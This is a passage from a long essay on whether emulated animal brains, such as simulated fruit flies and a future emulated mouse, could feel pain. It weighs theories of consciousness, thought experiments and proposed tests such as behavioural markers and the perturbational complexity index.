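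The calculation shows what the theory implies, not that the theory is true. It may not even conflict with careful versions of functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that the computer uses a different algorithm from the four gates, so the two produce the same outputs through different computations, and most functionalists care about more than outputs.

Supporters of the theory have an example that is harder to answer this way. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems of three units each, which give the same outputs for the same inputs and pass through the same sequence of overall states. The theory's verdicts on them still differ because their units are connected differently, and under the theory one of them splits into two separate systems.

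Even here, a functionalist like Chalmers could agree that the systems differ, since he also counts how each part depends on the others. He disagrees with the theory about what counts as a part. If the programmer changes the numbers that represent one emulated neuron, the numbers for its neighbours soon change too, just as a change to one neuron in a fly would affect its neighbours. Chalmers would count that as one part affecting another. Tononi holds that the only real parts are in the hardware, and that the emulated neurons are a way of describing what the hardware does.

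The theory also attributes consciousness to things that most people would not consider conscious. It implies that four logic gates have some faint experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objected that under the theory, a large enough version of a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than any human. Tononi wrote a 14-page reply that accepted a similar conclusion about a plain grid of units, and suggested that Aaronson stare at a blank wall and notice how much experience there is in seeing empty space. Readers who find these conclusions incredible have a reason to doubt the theory's conclusions about computers too.

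### The same fly on a different chip

Neuromorphic hardware imitates the physical layout of a nervous system. In the purest designs, each model neuron has its own circuit and its own wires to its neighbours, and all the circuits work at once. Tononi and Koch think that a machine with connections and dynamics like a brain's could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), another defence of integrated information theory, says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

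Two laboratories could run the same emulated mouse, one on ordinary processors and one on a brain-like (neuromorphic) chip, and see identical behaviour. According to the theory, only the second mouse might feel anything. Even a neuromorphic chip wouldn't guarantee feeling, because some of these chips save space by sharing one physical circuit among many model neurons, and they would probably score much lower on the theory's measure.

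Biological naturalists give a less definite answer. Some neuromorphic chips pass spikes between their parts. Others use continuously varying voltages, so what they do depends more on their material. Seth describes an extreme case from the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson used an evolution-like search to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting designs depended on how far a component was from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Seth thinks such machines are more plausible candidates for consciousness than ordinary computers, but on the stronger versions of his view they would also have to be alive. He worries more about organoids, small brain-like structures grown from human stem cells, than about new language models. Godfrey-Smith would want to know whether brain-like rhythms spread through a neuromorphic chip.

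Today's simulated flies and worms run on ordinary processors, so both groups can dismiss the idea that they feel anything. That would be harder to do for a future emulated mouse if engineers moved it to brain-like chips to save electricity.

### The unfolding argument

If two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious, it is hard to see how anyone could tell which one it is. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this problem to object to integrated information theory. For any network with loops that runs for a limited time, there is a network without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. To build it, an engineer copies the original network once for each time step and connects each copy to the next. Doing this for one second of Shiu's fly model, in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, would take 10,000 copies, or about 1.3 billion model neurons.

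The theory gives the twin a score of zero. But the twin of a human brain would say and do everything the original did. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, so none could support the claim that only the original is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues more generally that if changing a mechanism can remove consciousness without changing any outward response, the mechanism can't be necessary to explain the data.

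Defenders reply that the theory takes consciousness to depend on what a system is, while the objection assumes it depends on what the system does. Each of us also has evidence from our own experience, which we know directly rather than by watching behaviour. Researchers can test the theory in people, for example by comparing waking brains with deeply sleeping or anaesthetised ones. If it does well in those tests, they can apply it to systems that can't be tested in the same way.

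This reply shows that the theory isn't empty, but it faces the same difficulty as Seth. Loops may accompany consciousness in human brains without being what makes those brains conscious. The unfolding argument also threatens other views on which consciousness depends on what happens inside a system. Functionalists, for example, usually deny that an enormous table of stored responses would feel anything, even if it behaved exactly like a fly. No test of behaviour could prove them right either, so they too have to rely on something besides behaviour.

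### Playing back a brain

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that separates a brain's activity from what causes it. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in every neuron. The experiment then has three steps.

First, the machine plays the recording back into the same neurons. Electrodes force each cell to fire exactly when it fired before, whatever its neighbours do. The woman presses the button again, although no neuron is now causing another to fire. Next, the researchers block all the synapses in her brain, which doesn't change the firing because the machine already controls it. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive elsewhere, and play the recording into both pieces. If she still sees green after that, it is hard to say why further cuts should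 matter, and enough of them would leave her experience belonging to single neurons scattered across the world.

Integrated information theory gives the clearest answer, which is that the woman stops seeing green at the first step because her neurons no longer affect one another. Biological naturalists could disagree among themselves. Gidon and colleagues note that for Searle, the answer depends on which powers of living tissue produce consciousness. If consciousness depends on how a spike travels along a nerve fibre, she may go on seeing green, since the replayed spikes still travel. Theorists who identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field could say that her experience lasts until the surgery changes the field's shape. Godfrey-Smith's view might give a similar result if the machine reproduced the brain's rhythms as well as its spikes.

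Seth's view gives a reason to think the woman in this case has feelings and a reason to doubt it. Her cells are alive and still maintaining themselves, but her brain no longer predicts or regulates anything, because the recording will run the same way whatever happens to her body. Seth would have to decide whether the living material or the regulation matters more, which ordinary cases never force him to do.

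The thought experiment also raises a problem for the comparison of consciousness to digestion. If researchers recorded a stomach's muscle contractions and enzyme releases and made the same stomach repeat them, it would digest food. A heart made to repeat its recorded beats would pump blood. If a brain made to repeat its recorded activity would not feel, then consciousness differs from digestion and circulation in some important way.

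An emulated animal's brain activity would be easy to replay. *FlyJack*, the blackjack-playing fly, already uses stored simulations of its brain during play. A laboratory could save one run of an emulated mouse in pain and play it back a million times. Most functionalists would say that the playback adds no suffering, because the stored numbers no longer change in response to anything, including one another.

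But functionalists also face a puzzle. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of five neurons that responded to coloured light. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one. They recorded the response to green, then attached a simulated device that compared each neuron's activity with the recording and injected current whenever the two differed. Under red light, the device supplied the missing current, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

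Then they showed the network green light with the device switched on. The neurons matched the recording without any help, so the device did nothing. But with the device on, the network would have responded the same way to any other colour. Functionalists define a computation partly by what the system would do with other inputs, so on their view the idle device had changed the computation. If experience depends on the right computation, switching on a device that does nothing could alter or even end an experience.

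A functionalist can reply that an idle device may still make a difference, just as a guard outside an unlocked door changes what a prisoner can do even if the prisoner never tries the door. It is harder to believe that such unused possibilities affect what someone is feeling now. Integrated information theory also implies that they do, and its supporters accept this. They even hold that a brain in which every neuron is silent could be highly conscious, provided the neurons could still affect one another. The device is less of a problem for biological naturalists, because it leaves living tissue doing what it would have done anyway.

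Gidon and colleagues infer that people are more likely to see consciousness in machines that lack it than to overlook it in machines that have it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the puzzle it raises applies to brains as much as to computers. But the experiment does show that "the same computation" is a less straightforward idea than it seems.

Replay may become an ethical problem in living animals first. If researchers could replay the brain activity of a mouse in agony, the mouse would writhe and squeal. On some theories this would be cruel, while on others the mouse would feel no more than it does under a strong anaesthetic. Visual implants might eventually provide a clue about which theories are right. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see simple patterns, and engineers want to add more electrodes. If experience depends on neurons affecting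 one another, adding electrodes beyond some number should make the patient see less.

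## How much of a brain must be copied for feeling to carry over?

Functionalists who think an emulated animal could feel still have to say which of the brain's computations produce feeling. Every model leaves something out, and feeling can carry over only if it didn't depend on what was omitted. Eon's fly has no hunger, no hormones and no ability to learn. Whether that rules out feeling depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Neuroscientists have at least half a dozen theories that a computer program could in principle satisfy.

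### What the theories require

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory to explain how seeing something differs from merely processing it. When light reaches the eye, signals first travel forward through the brain's visual areas, which is enough to detect simple features. Lamme thinks conscious sight begins only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so that the brain can separate objects from their background and form an organised scene. Some of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't see the first one, although it can still affect how they respond.

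Global workspace theory would require more of the brain to be copied. A brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, such as those for sight, memory and movement. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared workspace, which makes it available to all of these systems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which monkeys moved their eyes to one place if they had seen a faint stimulus and to another if they hadn't. Early visual activity depended on whether the stimulus was there, while activity at the front of the brain matched the monkey's answer, even when it reported a stimulus that wasn't there. Supporters of recurrent processing reply that this frontal activity may come from reporting rather than seeing.

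According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. In the version easiest to look for in a program, the system monitors its own perceptions and tells the reliable ones from noise. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory concerns a narrower kind of self-knowledge. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, summarises it as the view that consciousness results from the brain's simplified model of its own attention.

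Taking an evolutionary approach, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for an ability that only conscious animals would be likely to have. They chose what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn what a new combination of sights or smells means, connect it with something that happens after a delay, build on what it has learned, and revise its judgement when circumstances change. They offer this as a sign of consciousness in animals, so it might not be a sign of consciousness in a program that achieves the same learning by quite different methods.

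Other scientists think feelings came before perception and thought. Jaak Panksepp traced basic emotions to old structures beneath the cortex. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling is how a brain keeps track of competing needs, such as food and safety, and decides which is most urgent. The brain does this partly with neuromodulators such as dopamine. Solms's view is close to Seth's account of emotion, but Solms thinks an artificial system could use feeling in the same way.

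Only this last group of theories explains much about why an experience is unpleasant. The others explain how a state becomes conscious, whether it is a pain or the sight of a blue patch. To feel pain, an emulated animal would need both a state that registers harm as bad and whatever makes that state conscious.

### The indicator method

Since nobody knows which theory is right, Butlin and 18 other philosophers and scientists proposed drawing on several. They derived 14 "indicator properties" from the theories, such as a workspace with limited capacity, and suggested checking a machine's design for each one. The more of these properties a machine has, the more likely it is to be conscious. Its behaviour is weak evidence, because a machine trained on human data can imitate signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious, which Birch calls the gaming problem.

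The method uses functionalism as a working hypothesis and leaves out integrated information theory. An assessor has to consider how closely the machine's processing matches what a theory describes, how good the evidence for that theory is, and how likely functionalism is to be true. In 2023 the group examined several AI systems, including one trained to control a virtual rodent, and found no strong candidate for consciousness. A 2025 update kept the same approach.

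*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary from 2026, expresses the reasoning as a formula:

odds after the check = odds before × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

Suppose someone thinks it 5% likely that a simulated fly is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose 80% of conscious systems have a certain kind of learning, and only 20% of unconscious ones do. If the fly has it, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the fly lacks it, they fall to 1 to 76, or about 1.3%. But the 80% and 20% are invented, and researchers have no collection of machines already known to be conscious or not, which they would need to check such figures.

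The table compares three simulated flies against the main requirements. It includes unlimited associative learning and bodily needs, which are not listed separately among the 14 indicators. "Not shown" means the model's makers have published no evidence that it meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Shiu's brain model | Eon's fly | *Doom* fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing: loops in the processing | Yes, from the wiring | Yes, from the wiring | Yes, from the wiring |
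| Recurrent processing: an organised scene | No, tested mainly on taste and touch | Not shown; vision barely affects behaviour | Not shown |
| Global workspace: specialised systems in parallel | Yes, from the wiring | Yes, from the wiring | Yes, from the wiring |
| Global workspace: competition and broadcast | Not shown; most neurons stay silent | Not shown | Not shown |
| Higher-order: monitoring its own perceptions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
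| Attention schema: a model of its own attention | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Unlimited associative learning | No, fixed synapses | No, fixed synapses | A learning rule, but no evidence of learning |
| Affect: bodily needs, hormones, neuromodulation | No | Largely missing | Only a dopamine pulse |
| Agency and embodiment: learning from feedback, predicting the effects of its own actions | No | A body, but no learning | Not shown |

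The "yes" entries all come from copying the wiring, and they are the least informative. Many ordinary AI systems also have loops in their processing. Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that loops in the algorithm might be enough, but he also suggested a biological version of his theory that no program could satisfy, because the loops must involve particular neurotransmitters and receptors. As for broadcast, even the strongest sugar signal in Shiu's model activated less than 0.4% of the neurons, which looks more like a reflex than a message to the whole brain.

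Some of the gaps may also exist in the living fly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives an example, with invented scores, in which a living fly has all six signs of a self-regulating body but only four of seven computational signs. The missing signs include metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. If living flies do lack it, a more accurate copy would lack it too. But living flies do have hunger and learning, which the modellers left out.

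Counting the gaps would also exaggerate the case against Eon's fly, because one omission can cause several gaps. Fixed synapses, for example, rule out both open-ended learning and learning from feedback.

### Is a hit in *Doom* painful?

The fly that plays *Doom* has a punishment signal, which looks more like pain than anything in Eon's fly. After each hit, a pulse to two dopamine neurons changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to a neuron called MBON11, according to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian gaming site Playground.ru. In a living fly, MBON11 carries signals out of the mushroom body, a memory centre, and changes to its inputs help the fly avoid whatever came just before a punishment. So Wormuth, unlike Shiu, gave his model a rule for learning.

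However, the game, not the simulated fly, detects the injury. When the game registers damage, the program sends a pulse directly to two dopamine cells that would normally respond only after nerves elsewhere in the fly had reacted to harm. This matters for recurrent processing theory, if the theory applies to pain at all. The fly would need to perceive the harm, perhaps as being in a particular part of its body, and loops of activity would have to organise that perception. A pulse to the two cells doesn't give the fly such a perception.

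A global workspace theorist would count a hit as painful only if its signal beat competing signals and became available to the systems that control movement, feeding and memory. A change in the inputs to one memory neuron would not be enough. Wormuth could look for this wider spread by recording the whole model after each hit.

On a higher-order theory, a simulated fly would have to represent itself as hurting to feel pain, or at least be able to tell a real signal of harm from noise. On attention schema theory, it would need a model of its own attention to the harm. Nobody has reported either capacity in a simulated fly, and living flies may not have them.

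Learning is easier to test. If the fly can learn, then after a few hits it should avoid a new combination of sights that came shortly before the hits, and later avoid whatever predicts that combination. Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that his fly learns to survive longer, and Playground.ru reports that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning.

Theories based on affect would require the hit to change something in a body. *Dopamine cells slow the heart during danger, new fruit fly research indicates* (Dolan, 2026) describes four dopamine neurons that briefly slow a living fly's heart when a puff of air startles it. The same cells make the fly walk more. When the researchers slowed the heart directly with pulses of light, the fly also walked more, so the change in heartbeat may itself help to drive the escape. The *Doom* fly has no heart, so a hit cannot affect it in this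 way. Biologists are still identifying the cells involved in a fly's response to danger. The Transmitter's *New imaging combo uncovers expanded threat-processing network* (2026) reported in December that researchers had combined two kinds of microscopy to find more neurons that respond to threats.

A hit in *Doom* therefore falls well short of pain on all these theories. It is a teaching signal, and many game-playing programs also adjust their parameters after a loss. The possibility of pain would be harder to dismiss if the punishment signal spread through the fly's simulated brain, changed its simulated heartbeat and left it wary of the corridor where it had been shot.

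### Copies that go wrong

Later emulations may include every system and still get some of them wrong, because of a bad scan or a badly chosen setting. The theories give little support to the idea that a copy half as accurate would feel half as much. In the neural version of global workspace theory, a signal either sets off lasting activity across the workspace or it doesn't. Gradually weakening the connections might therefore make no difference at first, until a small further reduction ended the experience.

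Copying only part of a brain might produce no feeling. Butlin and colleagues doubt that visual areas kept active in a dish would be conscious, even if they did everything recurrent processing theory describes. The same doubt applies to an emulation of only a mouse's visual system.

A fault could also leave the copy worse off than the original. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, has considered this mainly for people. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him warning that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge quotes a passage in which he imagines large numbers of emulated "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain. If they can feel, faulty scans could harm them too.

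In the flies that became oversensitive after losing a leg, the injury had weakened inhibition in the nerve cord. A modeller could accidentally create a similar imbalance, for instance by treating an inhibitory chemical as excitatory. If a faithful copy of a mouse can feel pain, a copy with too little inhibition might feel it at every touch.

An emulated fly might also have cravings that no healthy fly has if the emulation included certain dopamine neurons but not the brain's controls on them. The Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour's *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward* describes flies that learned to associate a smell with direct stimulation of these neurons. Hungry flies then pursued the smell, ignoring food and enduring electric shocks. Flies don't ordinarily do this, and the researchers inferred that a normal brain tightly controls these neurons.

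Leaving slow chemicals out of a model could increase or reduce any pain the emulation feels. Some of the mammalian brain's own painkillers are neuropeptides, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as especially hard to track across a whole brain. An early mouse emulation might therefore have the fast wiring that signals harm without the chemistry that later relieves pain. But other slow chemicals prolong pain, so leaving them all out could just as easily reduce it.

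A faulty copy's behaviour may not reveal whether it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the example of people with complete locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can't move at all. Eon Systems' virtual fly has a small gap of the same kind between brain activity and movement. In its brain model, an approaching shadow activates neurons that trigger escape in living flies, but Eon has not connected these neurons to an escape movement, so the virtual fly stays where it is. An emulated mouse that lay still might feel nothing, or it might feel something and be unable to show it.

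Most serious faults would probably prevent any coherent experience. Simulated networks with badly wrong settings tend to fall silent or fire all at once, much as a brain does in a major seizure, when people usually lose consciousness. The crudest copies are therefore the least likely to suffer. A copy that can sustain an experience but has errors its makers haven't noticed is more worrying.

### From wiring to molecules

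*From cacophony to hierarchy* defines how much detail is enough using a "critical level" for consciousness, the coarsest description of a brain that still includes everything consciousness depends on. Two brains that match at this level have the same experiences, even if they differ in finer details, but brains that match only at a coarser level may have different experiences.

An emulation could include detail at any of these levels:

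1. **Wiring:** which neurons connect, how many synapses they share, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. Shiu's model has little more than this.
2. **Strength and change:** how strong each synapse is, and how learning alters it.
3. **Cell type and shape:** how different kinds of neuron respond, and how the branches of a single neuron process signals before it fires.
4. **Slow chemistry:** neuromodulators, neuropeptides and hormones, and perhaps glia, the brain's other main type of cell.
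5. **Molecules:** the ion channels and receptors in each cell, and possibly the changing shapes of individual proteins.

This is not a strict order of importance. Hormones might matter more to an animal's feelings than the shapes of its neurons, and a modeller could include one without the other. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether emulations will have to include molecular detail. Wiring maps can help with some of the other levels. McKim et al. (2026), in *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, traced how a fly's senses connect to the cells that release its hormones. Such a map can show what might trigger a hormone's release, but not everything the hormone does afterwards.

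Researchers could test how much detail is needed to reproduce what a brain does by building two models of the same animal, one with an extra kind of detail, such as neuropeptides, and comparing their predictions in situations not used to build either. If the extra detail improves the predictions, the simpler model lacked something important. If adding finer detail no longer helps, even when the animal is hungry, injured or learning, the simpler model is probably detailed enough.

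Recordings alone can't settle this, because models with different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to switch particular neurons on or off in the animal and compare the results with the model's predictions. They recommend starting with worms, flies and larval zebrafish, and collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals. Datasets that combine even activity and wiring from one animal are extremely rare.

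Passing these tests would show that a copy processes information as the animal does. To find out which level of detail matters for feeling, researchers would also need evidence from people, who can say what they experienced. Suppose a drug made people unconscious without changing when any of their neurons fired. Firing alone would then not determine whether someone was conscious, and a model that reproduced it perfectly could still leave out feeling. If researchers looked hard for such cases and found none, they would have more reason to think that firing was enough, though they could never rule out an exception.

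The answer may differ between flies and mice. Mineault points out that fly brains have very similar wiring between individuals and that this wiring drives much of their behavior, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A model with fixed synapses might therefore reproduce a newly hatched fly fairly closely, while the same kind of model of an adult mouse might miss most of what the mouse has learned to fear.

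## What tests could show that an emulated animal feels something?

People usually judge what an animal feels by watching what it does. This test is less reliable for an emulated animal, because it can move convincingly for reasons unrelated to the brain it is supposed to copy.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In August 2026, the journal eLife published a study of a simulated fly that walks realistically with a worm's nervous system as its brain. Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill of the University of Washington built this "digital sphinx" as a warning about virtual animals like Eon's.

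The sphinx's brain is the connectome of *C. elegans*, with 302 model neurons. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the chemical the neuron releases determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so the model neurons' activity rises and falls smoothly. The body is a physics model of a fly. It has 42 motors to move its six legs and 148 sensor signals for the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.

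The team fed the 148 signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of what each neuron does in a living worm. A neuron that detects smells might therefore receive the angle of a fly's knee. They then added an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's joints. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, rewarding it for matching the recorded movements of real walking flies and leaving the worm's connectome unchanged.

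The sphinx's joints and legs moved much as a real fly's do, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Tuthill and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless and conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They think the trained network alone produces the movement, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

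They didn't test that last claim, and one of the reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the paper, asked them to. Another pointed out that worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. A third suspected that the method would be harder to apply to other behaviour, such as visual navigation. These are fair limits on the result. But if a virtual fly can walk this well with a worm's connectome, then walking well is no evidence that it has anything like a fly's brain. The same goes for behaviour that looks like pain. If somebody trained the same kind of network on recordings of injured flies, the sphinx would probably limp without being injured.

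The third reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered the problem if they had used a fly's connectome and wired up the senses correctly. One way is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives, as Shiu's team did with its feeding circuit. If a trained network is attached, the experimenter also has to retrain it after the shuffle. Otherwise the fly would probably fall over just because the network had adapted to the old wiring. If the retrained fly walks just as well, the walking didn't depend on the original wiring.

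### Markers and how to fake them

Biologists look for markers of feeling, such as nursing a wound or giving up food to avoid heat, and don't count walking as one. They could run the same experiments on a virtual animal. Birch compares the method to medical diagnosis. No single marker is decisive, because something without feelings could show any one of them, but if an animal shows many different ones, feeling may be the best explanation.

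At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness voted informally on which single test gives the best evidence that a non-human is conscious. They chose hedonic place preference, a test of whether an animal prefers a place it associates with something pleasant. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), which reports the vote, describes an artificial agent driven by very simple computations. It urges researchers to agree on their tests in advance, since critics may otherwise reject a test as soon as a machine passes it. This is reasonable, but critics sometimes have good reason to change their minds. If a very simple program passes, the test may have worked for animals only because they have so much else in common with people.

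The larger worry is the gaming problem, in which something meets the criteria for a trait without having the trait. Birch tried to move a charity's money out of fossil fuels, and found that funds designed to exclude the biggest fossil fuel companies still had oil multinationals among their largest holdings. The companies had met the criteria without having the commitment that the criteria were supposed to detect. Birch also describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A visitor might think that someone was torturing it, but engineers had programmed the face to respond to pressure.

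This problem is worst for language models, which learn from human writing. Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed questioning an AI about ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a conscious being should grasp easily. They wanted to keep the AI from reading about these ideas first. Birch objects that nobody could remove every such passage from the enormous amount of text a language model needs, and that without that text the model could hardly talk at all.

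Birch thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations avoid the problem, because neither a fish nor a faithful copy of one has information about which behaviour scientists find convincing. But he also warns that a system's designer can game the criteria, and the digital sphinx shows how that could happen without any intent to deceive. Its makers rewarded it for moving like a fly, much as a language model's makers reward it for writing like a person.

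A marker should therefore count only if the copied brain produces it and nobody trained or adjusted the model to show it. Builders could develop the model using only healthy animals and save injuries for the test. For example, they could remove a virtual fly's leg and then warm the floor. A living fly becomes oversensitive to heat several days after losing a leg, so a copy that did the same without training on injured flies would pass a hard test. Today's simulated flies cannot pass it because their nerve cells cannot die or change in response to injury.

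### Comparing the activity inside

Elamrani points out that behavioural tests can wrongly indicate consciousness where there is none, while tests of internal structure can miss it in a system organised differently from a brain. An emulated animal is easier to assess than most machines in this respect, because its organisation is meant to match that of an animal researchers can examine.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways of checking an emulation. Modellers can hold back some recordings of the living brain and see whether the model predicts them, or they can give the model a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. The digital sphinx does well on behaviour but would almost certainly fail a comparison with recordings, because the activity in its worm neurons follows the cycle of a fly's steps, which never happens in a worm.

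Answering questions about pain requires recordings that include injured, frightened or recovering animals. A model that predicts a resting mouse's brain activity might still fail to predict an injured mouse's.

### Measuring the response to a pulse

Tests of behaviour are no use if an emulated mouse can't move. Doctors have the same problem with people who are awake after a severe brain injury but don't respond. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, explains that such patients may be cut off from their senses, their muscles or both. Doctors can avoid relying on either by stimulating the brain directly and measuring its response.

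The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, turns the result into a number:

1. A magnetic coil beside the head activates a small patch of the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response.
2. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. For each place and each moment in the next 0.3 seconds, it writes 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there and 0 if it didn't.
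3. A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe this table of ones and zeros.

The index is then

PCI = *c* × log<sub>2</sub>*L* / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* measures how evenly ones and zeros are mixed, reaching 1 when there are equal numbers of each. A completely random table scores about 1. Suppose a table has 10,000 entries, half of them ones. If the algorithm needs 300 patterns to describe it, the index is about 0.40. If the whole cortex switches on and off together, the table is so repetitive that 50 patterns might be enough, and the index falls to about 0.07. A high score requires activity that spreads widely but differs from place to place.

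Researchers set a cutoff of 0.31 using healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate. Everyone who was awake, dreaming or under ketamine scored above it, and everyone in non-dreaming sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol, midazolam or xenon scored below it. Ketamine is also an anaesthetic and leaves people unresponsive, but they often describe vivid experiences afterwards.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tried the index on 24 patients in Moscow. It was above the cutoff in 11 of the 12 who were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight but reliable signs of awareness. In an earlier, larger study, the index had detected 94.7% of such patients. It was also above the cutoff in 4 of the 11 Moscow patients who showed only reflexes. These four may have been conscious without being able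 to show it, or the index may have been wrong. After six months, one of them had begun to show signs of awareness, two had not improved, and the team did not know the outcome for the fourth.

*Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 182 studies that used this index or related measures. In every study that compared conscious with unconscious people, the conscious people had more complex brain activity. The index also works in rodents. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) found that stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes produced complex responses when the rats were awake and far simpler ones under propofol or sevoflurane.

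Researchers could therefore send a virtual pulse through an emulated mouse's cortex and compare the response with those of awake and anaesthetised mice. Flies would be harder to test. They have no cortex, so the human cutoff doesn't apply to them. Researchers set that cutoff with the help of people who could say whether they had been conscious, which flies can't do.

### What the index would mean in software

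In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025), Sacha, Tesler and colleagues calculated the index for a computer model of a human brain. The model represents each of 68 regions with a few equations for the average activity of its neurons, and the researchers used brain scans to set the connections between regions. In simulated wakefulness, the effects of a pulse spread across the cortex. Only a few regions responded when the team simulated sleep or anaesthesia, mostly straight after the pulse, and the index was lower.

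Few people would conclude that changing this model's settings makes it conscious. A high score in software shows that the program reproduces a pattern that goes with consciousness in people. In a patient, the same score is good evidence of consciousness because we already know that human brains can be conscious.

The index can also mislead when applied to systems unlike a brain. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes artificial agents for which a similar measure gave the opposite of the expected result. Agents with more tightly connected parts scored lower, because the parts tended to repeat one another, while disorganised activity in a failing agent could score highly. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) found a similar problem with a different test, which examines whether a brain's response to a stimulus switches between two states or increases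 gradually. The version designed for people, when applied to simulated data made to resemble a language model's, reported two states in up to 651 of 1,000 cases where the response was actually gradual.

An emulated mouse should cause fewer problems of this kind than a language model, because its neurons have voltages that correspond to those of a real mouse. The index grew out of the same ideas as integrated information theory. Even so, the theory's supporters would not accept a high score as evidence that the mouse feels anything, because the virtual pulse tests the simulated neurons and not the computer's physical parts.

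### Virtual painkillers and missing neurons

Pain researchers learn a lot by giving an animal a drug or damaging part of its nervous system, and they could do both in an emulation. A virtual drug changes the model's receptors or synapses as the real drug would. Sacha and colleagues simulated propofol mainly by making inhibitory signals fade more slowly, with a time constant of 7 milliseconds instead of 5. *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics* simulated the effects of LSD and psilocybin in models of individual brain-injured patients, then measured how each model recovered from a disturbance.

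This kind of test can expose mistakes in a model. Ketamine and xenon both block the same type of receptor, so Sacha and colleagues simulated both drugs with the same change, which shortened excitatory signals, and the index fell. In people, the index falls under xenon but stays high under ketamine, so a model that treats the two drugs alike can't reproduce both results.

A good test for an emulated mouse would be to injure a virtual paw and offer it two drinks, one containing a virtual painkiller. The drug should act only on the simulated receptors that the real one affects. If the programmers wrote a rule that the drug reduces limping, they would learn nothing from the result. An injured mouse should come to prefer the drugged drink more strongly than a healthy mouse does, as rats with arthritis do. That preference would be better evidence of feeling than a weaker withdrawal reflex, because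 some painkillers also dampen reflexes in the spinal cord, which may involve no feeling.

Shiu's fly model has no receptors for a drug to act on, but researchers can already remove or silence its neurons. With the newer map of the male fly, they could test Khuong and colleagues' explanation that injured flies become oversensitive because they lose GABA neurons in the nerve cord. They would remove about 40% of those neurons and see whether the virtual fly tried to escape from a floor at 38 °C, a temperature that healthy flies hardly react to. If it did, the model would have reproduced a real effect of injury through what appears to be the real mechanism.

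### What a perfect score would leave open

An emulated mouse could pass all of these tests. It would guard its injured paw, choose the painkiller, and respond to a pulse as an awake mouse does until someone gave it virtual propofol. A biological naturalist could expect these results and still deny that the mouse feels anything, because a faithful emulation by definition passes whatever tests the animal passes. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise says that a working emulation of a human brain need not be conscious unless functionalism is true.

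A test can change our estimate of whether an emulated animal feels something only if the animal's chance of passing depends on whether it does. If a perfect copy would pass whether or not it felt anything, passing is not evidence either way.

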